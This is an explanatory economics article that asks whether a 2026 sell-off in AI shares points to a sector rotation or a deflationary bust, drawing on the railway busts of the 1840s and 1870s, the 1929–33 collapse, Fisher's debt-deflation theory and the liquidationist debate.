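# Would an AI market correction be a sector rotation or a deflationary bust? The record of past technology-led downturns

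## What a sector rotation and a deflationary bust are

When a boom in a new technology ends, forecasters usually disagree over whether a sector rotation or a deflationary bust will follow. In a sector rotation, shares in the booming industry fall while shares in other industries hold steady or rise. A deflationary bust is a broad fall in spending that pushes the general level of prices down. Railways, radio and the internet all boomed and crashed, and the debate is now about artificial intelligence (AI). *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction* (Faridi, 2026) reports that by the start of December 2026 a sell-off in AI shares had taken the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, into a correction (a fall of at least 10 percent from its recent peak) and wiped out its gains for the year.

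Joseph Brusuelas, chief economist of the accounting and consulting firm RSM, expects the milder outcome, a sector rotation. He said in early December that investors fled into cash in 2008 but this time will move their money to other parts of the economy and the market, according to *什么信号？AI交易波动剧烈，华尔街正悄悄转向* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) leaves open whether AI is a bubble, but argues that if it is, the burst "will almost surely cause a recession", probably a worse one than followed the technology boom of the 1990s, with unemployment high for years afterwards. Professional investors are similarly divided. *Wall Street's Loudest Voices Split on Whether the AI Trade Is Finished* (Thoelcke, 2026) described one camp that saw AI shares at a discount and another that feared AI spending could stop suddenly,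 with nothing ready to offset the drop.

Brusuelas and Krugman could both turn out to be right. Brusuelas is forecasting what investors will buy, and Krugman is forecasting output and jobs.

### Share prices, resources and spending

A rotation happens on the stock exchange and can be over within days, without anyone having to close a factory or change jobs. In early July 2026 the PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip makers, lost 12 percent in two trading sessions while the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large American companies, reached a record. Investors were moving from chip makers to software companies, according to *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days as investors hunted* (Constantin, 2026).

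Reallocation is the movement of workers, equipment and credit from one industry to another, and it takes much longer. An electrician who wired data centers has to find a hospital or housing developer that is hiring, perhaps in another state, and some equipment has no other use.

Aggregate demand is total spending on an economy's output by households, firms, government and foreign buyers. Economists write it as

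Y = C + I + G + (X − M)

where C is household consumption, I is investment, G is government purchases, X is exports and M is imports, which come off the total because they are spending on other countries' output. If AI investment falls by $100 billion and spending on housing, factories and everything else rises by $100 billion, reallocation has changed the make-up of Y and left its size alone. If nothing rises to fill the gap, aggregate demand has fallen.

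People confuse a sector rotation with a deflationary bust when they talk about money "leaving tech". In a newspaper column, Rowley (2026) asks the usual question: *Where will investors go if or when the AI bubble pops?* That is a sensible question for an investor, but the answer would not tell a builder whether there will be work next year.

### What a falling share price frees, and what a cancelled data center frees

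Suppose a chip maker has 1 million shares trading at $100 each, for a market value of $100 million. Bad news arrives and the price drops to $70. Ana sells her 1,000 shares to Ben for $70,000, then uses the cash to buy shares in a supermarket chain from Carla. If Carla held out for a better price, supermarket shares have gone up, and news reports will say that money has moved from chips to groceries, although Ana, Ben and Carla together hold the same amount of cash as before. The chip maker's shareholders are $30 million poorer as a group, but nobody has received that $30 million.

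Clifford Asness, a founder of the investment firm AQR, has complained about this confusion for years. In *My Top 10 Peeves* (2014), he asked people to stop saying that there is a lot of cash on the sidelines. His reason, as quoted by the blog Real Investment Advice, is that anyone who sold shares to raise cash "sold to somebody", and that buyer gave up an equal amount of cash.

Prices can nonetheless move a long way on a small change in what investors want to hold. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) gives the example of a fund that must keep 80 percent of its assets in shares. It starts with $80 of shares and $20 of bonds, and it owns all the shares in the economy. A saver then moves $1 of bonds into it from a fund that holds only bonds. The mixed fund tries to buy 80 cents' worth of shares, but there are no others to buy, so the price rises until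 shares are again 80 percent of its assets, with $84 of shares and $21 of bonds. Eighty cents of attempted buying has added $4 to the value of the market. The proportional change in price is p = f/ζ, where f is the flow into shares as a fraction of their total value and ζ measures how readily investors cut their holdings when the price rises. Here ζ is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the 80 cents, a flow of 1 percent, raises the price by 5 percent.

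The same arithmetic applies to withdrawals. If an investor takes $1 out of the mixed fund, it ends with $19 of bonds and $76 of shares. The shares have lost $4 of market value, and no one has an extra $4 to spend elsewhere. Gabaix and Koijen estimate from American data that moving a dollar into or out of shares changes the market's value by $3 to $8. That is a minority view. When they surveyed economists, the median answer was that moving money into shares would not change the market's value at all, because in the standard theory prices follow expected dividends. The accounting is the same whichever view is right, since every purchase of an existing share is also a sale.

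Companies are the exception. The Aleph Blog's *Cash on the Sidelines* points out that cash passes from investors to a business when the business issues new shares, and back to investors when it buys its own shares. A boom in share prices therefore helps pay for construction, because a company can raise more money for each share it issues, while a slump makes that funding more expensive.

If a technology company cancels a $1 billion data center, it frees up electricians, the site's claim on the local power grid and the money lenders had set aside for the project. Several observers of the AI boom have argued that other industries were short of these resources. *Massive AI spending has a ‘crowding out’ effect* (Ma, 2025) reports the view of Neil Dutta, head of economic research at Renaissance Macro Research, that AI investment was lifting growth while doing some harm to other sectors. Ron Hetrick,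 an economist at the job-market data firm Lightcast, said in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) that "we have starved everything to feed one mouth." An opinion piece in The Spectator Australia lists advanced chips, electricity and specialist workers as the bottlenecks.

If Hetrick is right, many industries need the resources that AI would give up and are ready to take them on. But the cancelled project would also have been $1 billion of income for other people. An electrician between jobs puts off buying a car, and a lender that has just taken a loss on a data center may be unwilling to finance an apartment block. Economists have argued since the 1930s about how quickly freed resources are put to new use, and whether a slump helps or hinders that process.

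### Recession, deflation and financial crisis

The term "deflation" can be confused with the deflating of a bubble. Baker (2026) distinguishes the two in *The AI Bubble*. He writes that deflation is generally bad for an economy, but that a deflating bubble is welcome because a bubble means that money "is going to the wrong places". He acknowledges that the crash might still cause a recession.

Ben Bernanke (2002), then a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, defined deflation in his speech *Deflation* as a general decline in prices, and he emphasized the word "general". If the price of chips or rented computing power halves, the sellers suffer, but the economy is in deflation only if a broad measure such as the consumer price index also keeps falling. A drop in inflation from 4 percent a year to 2 percent is called disinflation, because prices are still rising. Inflation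 of minus 1 percent is deflation if it lasts more than a month or two.

According to Bernanke, deflation is almost always caused by a collapse in aggregate demand so severe that producers have to keep cutting prices to find buyers. Deflation can also be benign. Manmohan Kumar, who led an International Monetary Fund task force on deflation, noted in *Deflation* (2003) that prices can also dip because production has become cheaper, as in China at the time, and that output may then stay strong and share prices may even rise. Falling prices alone are therefore weak evidence of a bust, especially if the technology in question lowers costs.

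Deflations vary enormously in severity. Kumar describes brief dips of a percent or so, which can follow the bursting of a bubble and pass within a few quarters. In Japan, prices had been falling by about 1 percent a year for almost five years by 2003, while the economy stagnated. In the United States, prices fell by about 10 percent a year between 1930 and 1933. Debt makes the bad cases so damaging, because borrowers owe a fixed number of dollars, and those dollars become harder to earn when prices and incomes fall. Kumar adds that deflation shifts income from debtors to creditors, who tend to spend less of it, so demand weakens further.

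A recession is a broad decline in output and employment that lasts more than a few months. Most recessions do not involve deflation. In what Bernanke calls a "normal" recession, inflation stays at least modestly positive. People tend to overlook this ordinary outcome when they treat a rotation and a deflationary bust as the only two possibilities. A recession can also happen without a financial crisis, in which banks and other lenders fail or come so close to failing that they stop lending to sound borrowers.

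A rotation in shares can also accompany a recession. People keep buying food and electricity in hard times, so investors who fear a downturn often move into shares of the companies that supply them. 财联社 reported that in the month before Brusuelas spoke, technology shares fell by about 9 percent while utilities, industrial companies and makers of everyday consumer goods kept their gains. The strength of utilities and consumer goods makers fits Krugman's forecast about as well as Brusuelas's. The strength of industrial companies is better evidence for Brusuelas, since their orders usually shrink in a recession, but one month of share prices is weak evidence.

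### From a technology bust to the rest of the economy

A technology bust can reduce spending elsewhere through four channels.

- **Lower investment.** Companies in the booming industry cancel orders, and their suppliers lose revenue and lay off workers. Lower share prices also raise the cost of capital for other firms, as Kumar observed of the years after 2000.
- **The wealth effect.** Households spend less when what they own loses value. This reaches well beyond people who picked AI shares, because retirement accounts that track a whole index hold them too.
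- **Credit losses.** Lenders that financed the boom lose money and lend less to everyone. Arab News' *The AI bubble’s shaky math* cites the economic historians Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, who found that bubbles threaten the wider economy mainly when borrowed money feeds them and the losses reach banks.
- **Confidence.** Firms and households that expect hard times postpone hiring and large purchases. If enough of them do it, the hard times arrive.

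A central bank works against all this mainly through its policy rate, the short-term interest rate it sets. In the United States this is the rate on overnight loans between banks, and the Federal Reserve traditionally steered it by buying and selling securities. The policy rate affects long-term rates because, as Bernanke explained, a long-term rate is roughly an average of the short-term rates that investors expect over the life of the loan, plus a premium for tying money up. A cut that investors expect to last therefore lowers the rates on mortgages and corporate bonds. Some projects that were unprofitable at an interest rate of 7 percent become profitable at 5 percent, and families with cheaper mortgages have more left to spend. Lower rates also tend to support the prices of shares and houses, which reduces the wealth effect.

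Borrowers care about the real interest rate, which is the stated rate minus the inflation they expect. If the stated rate is 4 percent and people expect 3 percent inflation, the real rate is 1 percent. If a slump lowers expected inflation to 1 percent, the real rate rises to 3 percent, and the central bank has to cut by two points to offset the increase. It cannot cut much below zero, because lenders would rather hold cash than accept a much lower rate. When the policy rate is zero and prices are falling by 10 percent a year, even an interest-free one-year loan has a real cost of 10 percent, which reduces investment and home buying. Bernanke argued that a central bank at zero still has other tools, such as buying longer-term bonds, but he acknowledged that their effects are harder to judge and that preventing deflation is better than curing it. The level of interest rates at the end of a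 boom therefore matters a good deal, because it limits how far the central bank can cut.

### Five questions for every bust

The same five questions apply to each episode, from the railways to AI.

1. Did other shares hold up? A rotation requires that they did. If nearly everything fell together, it was a general crash.
2. How far did investment and output fall? Investment in the booming industry nearly always drops, so the thing to look for is whether other spending made up the difference.
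3. Did consumer prices fall, or did they only rise more slowly?
4. Did lenders fail, or did the losses stay with shareholders?
5. What did the central bank do, how soon, and how much room did it have to cut?

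## 1845 to 1933: railway and radio booms that ended in busts

### Britain, 1845 to 1850

The British railway mania of the 1840s was one of the largest private investment booms relative to the size of the economy. In 1847, the peak year for construction, railway companies spent £43.9 million, or about 7 percent of the country's output. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, equates that to more than $1 trillion in the American economy at the time he wrote. He notes elsewhere that the labourers who built the lines that year outnumbered the British Army by about two to one.

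The boom began in 1843, when harvests were good and interest rates low. Parliament had to approve every new line, because a railway needed the power to make landowners sell. It approved 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, when the existing network was little more than 2,000 miles long. Share prices began to fall while approvals were still rising. The best-known index of railway shares peaked at 167.9 in July 1845 and bottomed at 60.5 in October 1849, a fall of 64 percent. Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway that started at £50, rose to £120 and fell to £20 by the end of 1849.

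Campbell's *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'* (2010) compares an index of railways already running in 1843 with an index of the twenty largest non-railway companies. From August 1845 to the end of 1850, the railway index fell 58 percent and the other fell about 10 percent. That is close to a sector rotation, but the twenty companies were banks, insurers, canals, docks, gas companies and a waterworks. Most manufacturers and merchants were partnerships without listed shares, so share prices did not cover many of the firms that a slump in trade would hurt first.

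Construction kept growing for two years after share prices peaked. The figures below come from the historical series Odlyzko compiled, and "other investment" is his total minus railway investment.

| Year | Railway investment (£m) | Other investment (£m) | GDP at current prices (£m) | Consumer price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 13.1 | 33 | 537 | 115 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 39 | 580 | 121 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 44 | 604 | 141 |
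| 1848 | 33.1 | 38 | 580 | 115 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 35 | 588 | 105 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 34 | 534 | 102 |

The lag came from how investors paid. A buyer put down roughly a tenth of a share's full price and promised the rest in instalments, which the company would demand, or "call", as building went on. Suppose a buyer has paid £2 towards a £20 share. If the value of a fully paid share rises 7 percent to £21.40, the buyer can sell for about £3.40 and make 70 percent. Using share tables of the time, Campbell (2010), in *Bubbles and Leverage*, found that people who subscribed to a new railway in 1845 and sold on its first trading day beat the railway index by an average of 107 percent. Had they paid in full at the start, they would have made about 7 percent.

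Railway investors still owed instalments on their shares after prices fell. At the end of 1845, when shares had been falling for months, investors in 186 newly listed railways had paid £15.6 million of the £158 million they had promised. The remaining £142 million was more than a quarter of the country's annual output. Shareholders who stopped paying risked being sued or losing their shares, so many sold other assets to raise the money. Campbell examined 971 calls, as the demands for instalments were known, and found that a company's shares fell by an average of 9.7 percent relative to the railway index in the week of a call. Over a five-week window, the fall was only 4.7 percent. The partial recovery suggests that many holders sold because they needed cash, rather than because they had changed their minds about the railway.

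So construction in 1847 was paid for with money promised in 1845. Companies also preferred finishing half-built lines, which would earn a little, to abandoning them and earning nothing. Even in 1850, with shareholders in despair, railway investment was as high as in 1845 and higher than in any year before that.

Odlyzko estimates that the finished lines cost about 50 percent more than planned and took in 30 to 40 percent less revenue, and that running costs used half of the revenue instead of the expected 40 percent. On those estimates, with revenue 35 percent short, a line that had projected a return of 7 percent would earn about 2.5 percent, less than government bonds paid.

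Researchers disagree about whether investors should have seen this coming. Odlyzko thinks that by mid-1846 they had enough information to know that the railways as a group could not pay. Campbell argues that railway shares were no more expensive than other shares after adjusting for risk, current dividends and later dividend growth. His result depends heavily on the adjustment for later growth, which uses dividends that investors in 1845 could not have known. Without that adjustment, railways look overpriced for between 31 and 110 weeks, depending on the method. Campbell and Turner (2010), in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, found little support for a different explanation, based on a model by the economists Lubos Pastor and Pietro Veronesi in which share prices fall as the whole economy comes to depend on a new technology.

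The immediate cause of the financial crisis of 1847 was food. In the account given by Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, harvests failed in England and Ireland in 1846, and Britain imported grain, paying for it partly in gold. This drained gold from the Bank of England, which raised its interest rate in April 1847 and again in August. Merchants had agreed in advance to buy corn at high prices, but the price collapsed when a good harvest looked likely, and more than fifty corn merchants failed in August and September. In the third week of October, the Royal Bank of Liverpool and three other banks closed, and the Bank of England's reserve fell below £2 million, from £8 million in January.

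Railways made the crisis worse, though nobody has measured well by how much. They were calling up tens of millions of pounds just as merchants were desperate for credit. The Times described the struggle as "one of life or death between railways and trade", an early version of the complaint that AI investment crowds out other industries. A parliamentary committee later listed railway spending among the causes of the crisis. The railways got through it fairly easily, since most of their money came from individuals rather than banks, and they still spent £33 million the next year.

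Other investment did not make up for the lost railway construction. Between 1847 and 1850 it fell by £10 million, on top of a £31 million drop in railway investment. The money value of output fell by 12 percent, but consumer prices fell by 28 percent, which implies that the country was producing more goods in 1850 than in 1847, even though 1848 counts as a depression year. These series are rough reconstructions, and Odlyzko warns that they sometimes conflict with contemporary accounts of business conditions.

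The fall in prices was less alarming than it looks because it began in 1847, when bread was at famine prices. By 1848 the price index had only returned to its 1845 level, and it fell a further 11 percent by 1850. Much of this was benign deflation, since grain was plentiful again. Britain had something close to a rotation in its share market, a severe slump in investment and a short banking panic, but no lasting collapse in output.

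### United States, 1873 to 1879

American railroads relied on borrowing, whereas British ones had sold shares. After the Civil War they issued bonds to investors in New York, London and Frankfurt, and laid track across country that would not supply much traffic for years. Jay Cooke and Company, the bank that had sold the government's war bonds to the public, agreed to finance the Northern Pacific, a line planned from the Great Lakes to the Pacific coast. By 1873 the bank could not find enough buyers for the railroad's bonds and was lending the railroad its own money. It failed on September 18. Depositors rushed to withdraw their savings from other banks, and the New York Stock Exchange closed for ten days.

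Investors had little chance to rotate into other sectors because railroads made up most of the American share market. Share prices fell by nearly half between 1872 and the middle of 1877. Railroads laid more than 5,000 miles of new track in 1872 but fewer than 2,000 in 1875, and iron mills and locomotive works lost their best customers. By the usual count, 89 of the country's 364 railroads went bankrupt. When railroads defaulted on their bonds, the losses spread beyond shareholders to banks and bondholders who had expected a safe income.

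Prices then fell year after year, with consumer prices dropping by about 22 percent between 1873 and 1879 and wholesale prices by about a third. The panic contributed, but the larger cause was the government's plan for the currency. During the Civil War the Treasury had issued paper dollars, called greenbacks, that nobody could exchange for gold at a fixed rate. In 1873 it took about $1.14 in greenbacks to buy one gold dollar. Congress passed a law in 1875 promising to exchange greenbacks for gold dollars one for one from January 1879. For that to work, greenbacks had to gain value, so prices in greenbacks had to fall.

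The arithmetic is that of the equation of exchange,

M × V = P × Y

where M is the stock of money, V is the number of times a dollar is spent in a year, P is the price level and Y is the quantity of goods produced. If M and V stay the same while the economy produces 4 percent more each year, P has to fall by roughly 4 percent a year. Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, in *A Monetary History of the United States* (1963), explain the resumption of gold payments largely in this way. The government did not burn a great mass of greenbacks. It let the money stock grow slowly, and the economy outgrew it.

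A mechanism like this works only if output is growing, and in the traditional account of the 1870s, output shrank for most of the decade. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the private body that dates American recessions, dates the downturn from October 1873 to March 1879. At 65 months, it is the longest contraction on the NBER's list. The bureau's annual dating runs from 1873 to 1878.

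Davis (2005), in *An Improved Annual Chronology of U.S. Business Cycles since the 1790's*, cuts that to two years. Davis built an index from 43 series of physical production in manufacturing and mining, measured in units such as tons and yards, not dollars. He defined a peak as the last year before the index fell and a trough as the last year of consecutive decline. By that rule, industrial production fell from 1873 to 1875 and then began to grow.

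Davis also explains persuasively how the older dating went wrong. That dating goes back to Willard Thorp, who in the 1920s read old newspapers and trade journals and summarized each year as prosperity, recession, depression or revival. Newspapers of the 1870s printed the prices of cotton, flour and iron, but seldom the quantities sold. When prices kept falling, editors wrote that trade was bad, and Thorp, who checked his judgments against wholesale prices, agreed. But from 1790 to 1915, yearly changes in wholesale prices and industrial output had a correlation of only about 0.4. The press noticed downturns promptly but recoveries late. Of the 21 recessions in both chronologies, Davis dates the trough earlier in eight and later in none. The biggest revisions come after the War of 1812 and the panics of 1837 and 1873, when prices fell hard for years.

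His index leaves out farming, shops and railroad traffic, and a trough is when output stops falling, which may be long before workers have their jobs back. The newspapers were also right about the misery. Railroads cut wages repeatedly, and in July 1877 their workers began a strike that spread across much of the country. A company paying 7 percent on its bonds while prices fell by 4 percent a year faced a real interest rate of about 11 percent. On balance, the 1870s look like a sharp industrial recession within a much longer deflation that hurt debtors most.

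The United States had no central bank to respond. New York banks pooled their reserves and settled accounts with each other in certificates instead of cash, and the Treasury returned $26 million of retired greenbacks to circulation. In 1874 Congress passed a bill to increase the supply of paper money, but President Ulysses Grant vetoed it.

### United States, 1929 to 1933

Radio and electricity companies led the stock market of the 1920s. Commercial radio broadcasting began in 1920, and by 1930 two in five American families owned a set. About two-thirds of homes had electricity by then. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from about $95 in March 1928 to $505 in September 1929, adjusted for a share split, although the company had never paid a dividend. Investors in electric power mostly bought shares in holding companies, which owned controlling stakes in local utilities, often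 through several layers of indebted companies. Because of this debt, a small fall in the utilities' profits could wipe out the holding company's shareholders.

Much of the buying was on credit, which worried the Federal Reserve. During 1928 its New York bank, with the approval of the board in Washington, raised its discount rate, the rate at which it lent to commercial banks, from 3.5 to 5 percent. The two then argued for months, with New York wanting a higher rate and the board preferring to press banks directly to stop lending to speculators. On August 9, 1929, the New York bank raised its rate to 6 percent. Consumer prices were flat, so inflation did not justify the increase. Officials wanted to restrain share prices, but the higher rate also hurt other borrowers.

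The NBER dates the economy's peak to that same month, so the August increase came too late to have caused the downturn. The increases of 1928 are more plausible causes. Housing construction had been weakening well before the crash, and industrial production fell over the summer.

The Dow Jones Industrial Average peaked at 381 on September 3, 1929, lost almost a quarter of its value over two days in late October, and stood at 199 in mid-November. By July 1932 it had fallen to 41, down 89 percent from its peak. The Dow Jones average of utility shares also lost 89 percent from its 1929 peak, the average of railroad shares lost 93 percent, and Radio Corporation shares lost about 97 percent. The crash was general, with almost no sector rotation, so an investor who had foreseen the end of the radio boom and moved everything into railroads, the older technology, would still have lost almost everything.

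Private investment fell from about $17 billion in 1929 to around $2 billion in 1932, and household spending fell from $77 billion in 1929 to $46 billion in 1933. Between 1929 and 1933, real output shrank by more than a quarter and consumer prices fell by about 24 percent. By 1933, about one worker in four was unemployed.

Around 9,000 banks suspended business between 1930 and 1933. Depositors had no insurance, so a rumor was enough to start a run, and each run destroyed money across the system. Economists describe the link with the formula

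M = H × (1 + c) / (c + r)

in which H is the cash and reserves that the central bank supplies, c is the amount of cash people hold for each dollar of bank deposits, and r is the reserve that banks keep for each dollar of deposits. Say that c and r are both 0.10. Then every dollar of H supports $5.50 of money. Frightened depositors double their cash holdings, so c becomes 0.20, and nervous banks raise r to 0.12. The same dollar now supports only $3.75, and the money stock has shrunk by 32 percent although the central bank has withdrawn nothing. Friedman and Schwartz found that the American money stock actually fell by about a third between August 1929 and March 1933.

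The Federal Reserve cut rates after the crash, and by May 1931 the discount rate in New York was 1.5 percent. In September Britain left the gold standard, the system under which a country promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold. Foreign holders of dollars wondered whether the United States would leave next and began to demand gold. In October, during a wave of bank failures, the Federal Reserve raised the rate to 3.5 percent within about a week. In the spring and summer of 1932 it bought about $1 billion of government bonds, which put cash into the banks, and then stopped buying.

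### Fisher's debt-deflation mechanism

Irving Fisher of Yale, the best-known American economist of his day, lost a fortune in the crash after announcing that shares had reached a permanently high plateau. In *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933), he argued that an economy can survive booms and crashes by themselves, but that they turn into great depressions when it starts with too much debt and the price level then falls. He set out the sequence in nine links.

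1. Borrowers or lenders take fright and try to reduce debts, and borrowers sell goods and property in a hurry to raise cash.
2. Repaying a bank loan cancels the deposit used to pay it, so the stock of money shrinks. Money also changes hands more slowly.
3. The price level falls.
4. The net worth of businesses falls by a larger percentage, because their debts stay the same, and some go bankrupt.
5. Profits fall in the same way.
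6. Firms that are losing money cut output and lay off workers.
7. Pessimism spreads.
8. People hoard cash, which slows spending again.
9. Stated interest rates fall while real rates rise.

A hypothetical shoe company owns buildings and stock worth $150,000 and owes $100,000 at 6 percent. It sells 10,000 pairs a year at $5 and spends $40,000 on leather and wages. After $6,000 of interest, it makes a profit of $4,000.

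If every price and wage falls by 25 percent, sales bring in $37,500 and costs are $30,000, but the interest is still $6,000, so profit drops to $1,500. The buildings and stock are now worth $112,500. After subtracting the debt, the owners have $12,500 left, down from $50,000, a loss of three-quarters. This example understates the damage, because in practice wages and rents rarely adjust so quickly. If prices had fallen by 40 percent, profit would be zero and the company's property would be worth less than its debt, so the bank could also lose money.

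The owners prudently sell leather and shoes for whatever they will fetch and use the $15,000 they raise to pay the loan down to $85,000. At the start, they owed the equivalent of 20,000 pairs of shoes. At the new price of $3.75 a pair, they owe about 22,700. They have repaid 15 percent of the debt, yet its real burden has grown by 13 percent. One company selling this way would not affect prices, but when thousands do it in the same month, their sales drive prices down.

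If borrowers repay a share s of their debts while prices fall by a share p, the real burden of debt is multiplied by (1 − s)/(1 − p), which is greater than one whenever p is larger than s. In Fisher's words, "The more the debtors pay, the more they owe." He estimated that from 1929 to March 1933 Americans reduced their debts by about 20 percent, while the purchasing power of a dollar over wholesale goods rose by about 75 percent. The real burden therefore rose by about 40 percent (0.80 × 1.75 = 1.40).

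If the shoe company's debt becomes worth more shoes and the company pays it, the lender gains as much as the company loses. Total spending can still fall, because, as Kumar points out, creditors spend less of their income than debtors. It can also fall because a bankrupt company does not pay, and the bank that lent to it may close too. Ben Bernanke added in a 1983 article on the financial crisis of the 1930s that when a bank fails, its knowledge of which local borrowers are sound is lost, so good firms could not get loans even from banks that survived.

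Fisher's remedy followed from link three, the fall in prices. He said that raising the price level back to where it stood when people took out their loans would make the debts payable again. Others in the early 1930s thought governments should let the slump run its course and clear away bad investments. Fisher replied that a depression of this type did not clear away debts and would end only after almost universal bankruptcy.

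### How much the crash itself explains

The loss of share wealth after the 1929 crash appears to explain only a small part of the fall in household spending. Shares listed in New York were worth about $90 billion at the start of September 1929 and $16 billion in July 1932, a loss of $74 billion. A common modern rule of thumb is that households cut their annual spending by three to five cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. By that rule, the loss would have reduced spending by $2 billion to $4 billion, but household spending had fallen by $31 billion by 1933. The rule may fit the period badly, but it would have to understate the effect by a factor of eight or more for lost share wealth alone to explain the fall.

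Uncertainty about future income mattered more at the beginning. In *The Great Crash and the Onset of the Great Depression* (1990), Christina Romer found that in the months after the crash Americans bought far fewer cars and other durable goods, while their spending on perishables such as food rose slightly. If people had simply felt poorer, they would probably have cut back on both, but people unsure what they would be earning in a year would put off buying a car and keep buying groceries. Romer also found that before the Second World War production of consumer durables tended to fall when share prices became unusually volatile. Her argument accounts for a bad first year, and she does not use it to explain the next three.

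By April 1930 the Dow had regained about half of its losses since September 1929, and many people thought the worst was over. The first large wave of bank failures began that November, when Caldwell and Company, a Nashville investment bank, collapsed. It reached New York in December with the failure of the Bank of United States, an ordinary commercial bank despite its name. Friedman and Schwartz argue that without the banking panics and the Federal Reserve's passivity, the country would have had a fairly severe recession, but one far milder than the depression that followed.

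The economist Peter Temin objected in the 1970s that they had reversed cause and effect. He thought spending fell first, for reasons he could not fully identify, and reduced the demand for money. He pointed out that short-term interest rates dropped in 1930, whereas a shortage of money would normally have raised them. Fisher's ninth link, the gap between stated and real rates, partly answers this point. Temin's case is strongest for 1930, before the panics. Thousands of banks shut from 1931 to 1933, which makes it much harder to treat the shrinking money stock in those years as only a result of lower spending.

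### Gold, paper money and the central bank

Britain was on the gold standard throughout the railway bust, and the Bank Charter Act of 1844 required the Bank of England to hold gold against any notes it issued beyond a fixed amount. Huang and Thomas explain in *The ghost of crises past, present and future*, a post on the Bank's staff blog, that the Act unintentionally left the Bank hardly able to act as a lender of last resort, supplying cash to banks in a panic when nobody else will. On October 25, 1847, the prime minister and the chancellor wrote to the Bank authorizing it to issue more notes than the Act allowed. The letter restored confidence, and by December interest rates were well below their panic level. Dornbusch and Frenkel conclude in *The Gold Standard and the Bank of England* that suspending the law was the right policy. They also found that decisions by banks and depositors had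 changed the money stock independently of gold flows, so the gold standard never worked as automatically as textbooks describe.

American officials in the 1870s had more freedom because their paper currency was not limited by gold, and they used that freedom to bring prices down. The policy was gradual and its goal was public, so people could allow for falling prices in new contracts, although this did not help anyone who had borrowed in 1872. Industry could grow while prices fell by about 4 percent a year. Between 1929 and 1933 prices fell faster, and most borrowers had not expected them to fall at all.

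The Federal Reserve of 1931 was in roughly the same position as the Bank of England in early October 1847, with a legal requirement to back its notes partly with gold and a public that wanted cash. Economic historians still disagree about how tightly that requirement constrained the Fed. Friedman and Schwartz thought it had gold to spare and lacked only the will to act. Barry Eichengreen and other historians of the gold standard think that any large monetary expansion would have set off a run on the dollar. The United States had no equivalent of the 1847 letter, which let the Bank of England exceed its legal limit on notes, until Franklin Roosevelt took office in March 1933. He closed every bank for inspection, reopened the sound ones and within weeks took the dollar off gold. Wholesale prices began to rise, and industrial production grew by more than half between March and July.

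One recovery could be a coincidence, so Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs, in *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s* (1985), compared ten European countries that abandoned their gold parities at different dates. Those that did so early, among them Britain and the Scandinavian countries, had generally recovered much further by 1935. France kept its parity until 1936, and its factory output in 1935 was still well below the 1929 level.

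## Where labour and capital go when a boom ends: the argument since the 1930s

Some leading economists of the early 1930s opposed cheap money and public works. They saw a depression as the way an economy moves workers and capital out of bad investments, and thought stimulus would only delay the move. John Maynard Keynes and his followers replied that the fall in spending was itself the problem. Recent models combine the two views and help explain why some booms end in reallocation and others in a slump.

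### The liquidationists

De Long (1990), in *"Liquidation" Cycles*, reconstructs the reasoning of the first group, which included Friedrich Hayek, Lionel Robbins and Joseph Schumpeter. In Schumpeter's version, which De Long finds the clearest, every investment is a bet on the future, and some bets fail. A company builds a factory for customers who never arrive, or a new technology makes the factory obsolete. Its workers would be more useful elsewhere, but other employers cannot hire them until the factory lets them go. In a depression, many such closures happen together. Schumpeter thought that propping up demand would keep people in the wrong jobs, so a government could only exchange a depression now for a worse one later. Robbins went further and blamed central banks for prolonging the Depression by making money too easy after the crash.

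Herbert Hoover, president from 1929 to 1933, wrote in his memoirs that his Treasury secretary, Andrew Mellon, had a single formula: "Liquidate labor, liquidate stocks, liquidate the farmers, liquidate real estate." Hoover published this in 1952 and had reason to shift the blame, but De Long shows that the advice was close to what leading economists were saying.

De Long also turned the argument into a mathematical model. Firms that expect rapid productivity growth build ahead of demand. If they then learn that growth will be slower, they have an investment overhang, a stock of capital larger than current demand justifies. The sensible course is to stop building until the economy has grown enough to need the capital it already has. If the government instead holds interest rates down to keep construction going, it must eventually stop, because continuing would take ever larger amounts of new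 money. By then the overhang is bigger than it was at the start and takes longer to work off.

The model is sound if its premise is right, but De Long acknowledges that it does not explain why the workers become unemployed instead of moving straight to new jobs. The liquidationists attributed this to frictions such as labour unions, the cost of moving and poor information about vacancies. They advised reducing the frictions and leaving demand alone.

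### Keynes, Krugman and the hangover theory

Keynes started from the fact that one person's spending is another person's income. When a developer stops ordering bricks, the brickmaker's workers lose their wages and buy fewer shoes, so the shoe shop cuts its own orders. None of these cuts creates a new job for the bricklayer. In lectures in Chicago in 1931, he also disputed the liquidationists' premise. He argued that the construction of 1925 to 1929 had enormously enriched the world, and he saw little sign that the boom had been unbalanced.

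The later course of the Depression supports him. According to De Long, by 1936 the slump had erased all the net capital that Americans had accumulated between 1924 and 1929, yet activity and employment did not return to normal before the Second World War. Excess capital from the boom therefore could not have kept people out of work after 1936. De Long finds the liquidationist theory more plausible for the railroad cycles of the nineteenth century, when nobody knew how fast the American West would be settled.

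Krugman revived the dispute in a December 1998 article in the online magazine *Slate*, where he called the liquidationist view the "hangover theory." He accepted its account of how investment booms get out of hand but questioned why the whole economy should then slump. Every sale is also a purchase, so total spending equals total income, and people who decide to spend less on investment goods would seem to be deciding to spend more on consumption. He argued that a recession begins when a large part of the private sector tries to build up its cash at the same time, and that a central bank can supply that cash. His advice on the mistakes of the boom was to "junk the bad investments and write off the bad loans."

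He also had two objections to the idea that frictions cause the unemployment. First, if moving workers out of a bloated industry causes mass unemployment, moving them into it during the boom should have done so too, but jobs are easy to find in booms. Second, almost every industry shrinks in a recession, including those that ought to be hiring the freed workers.

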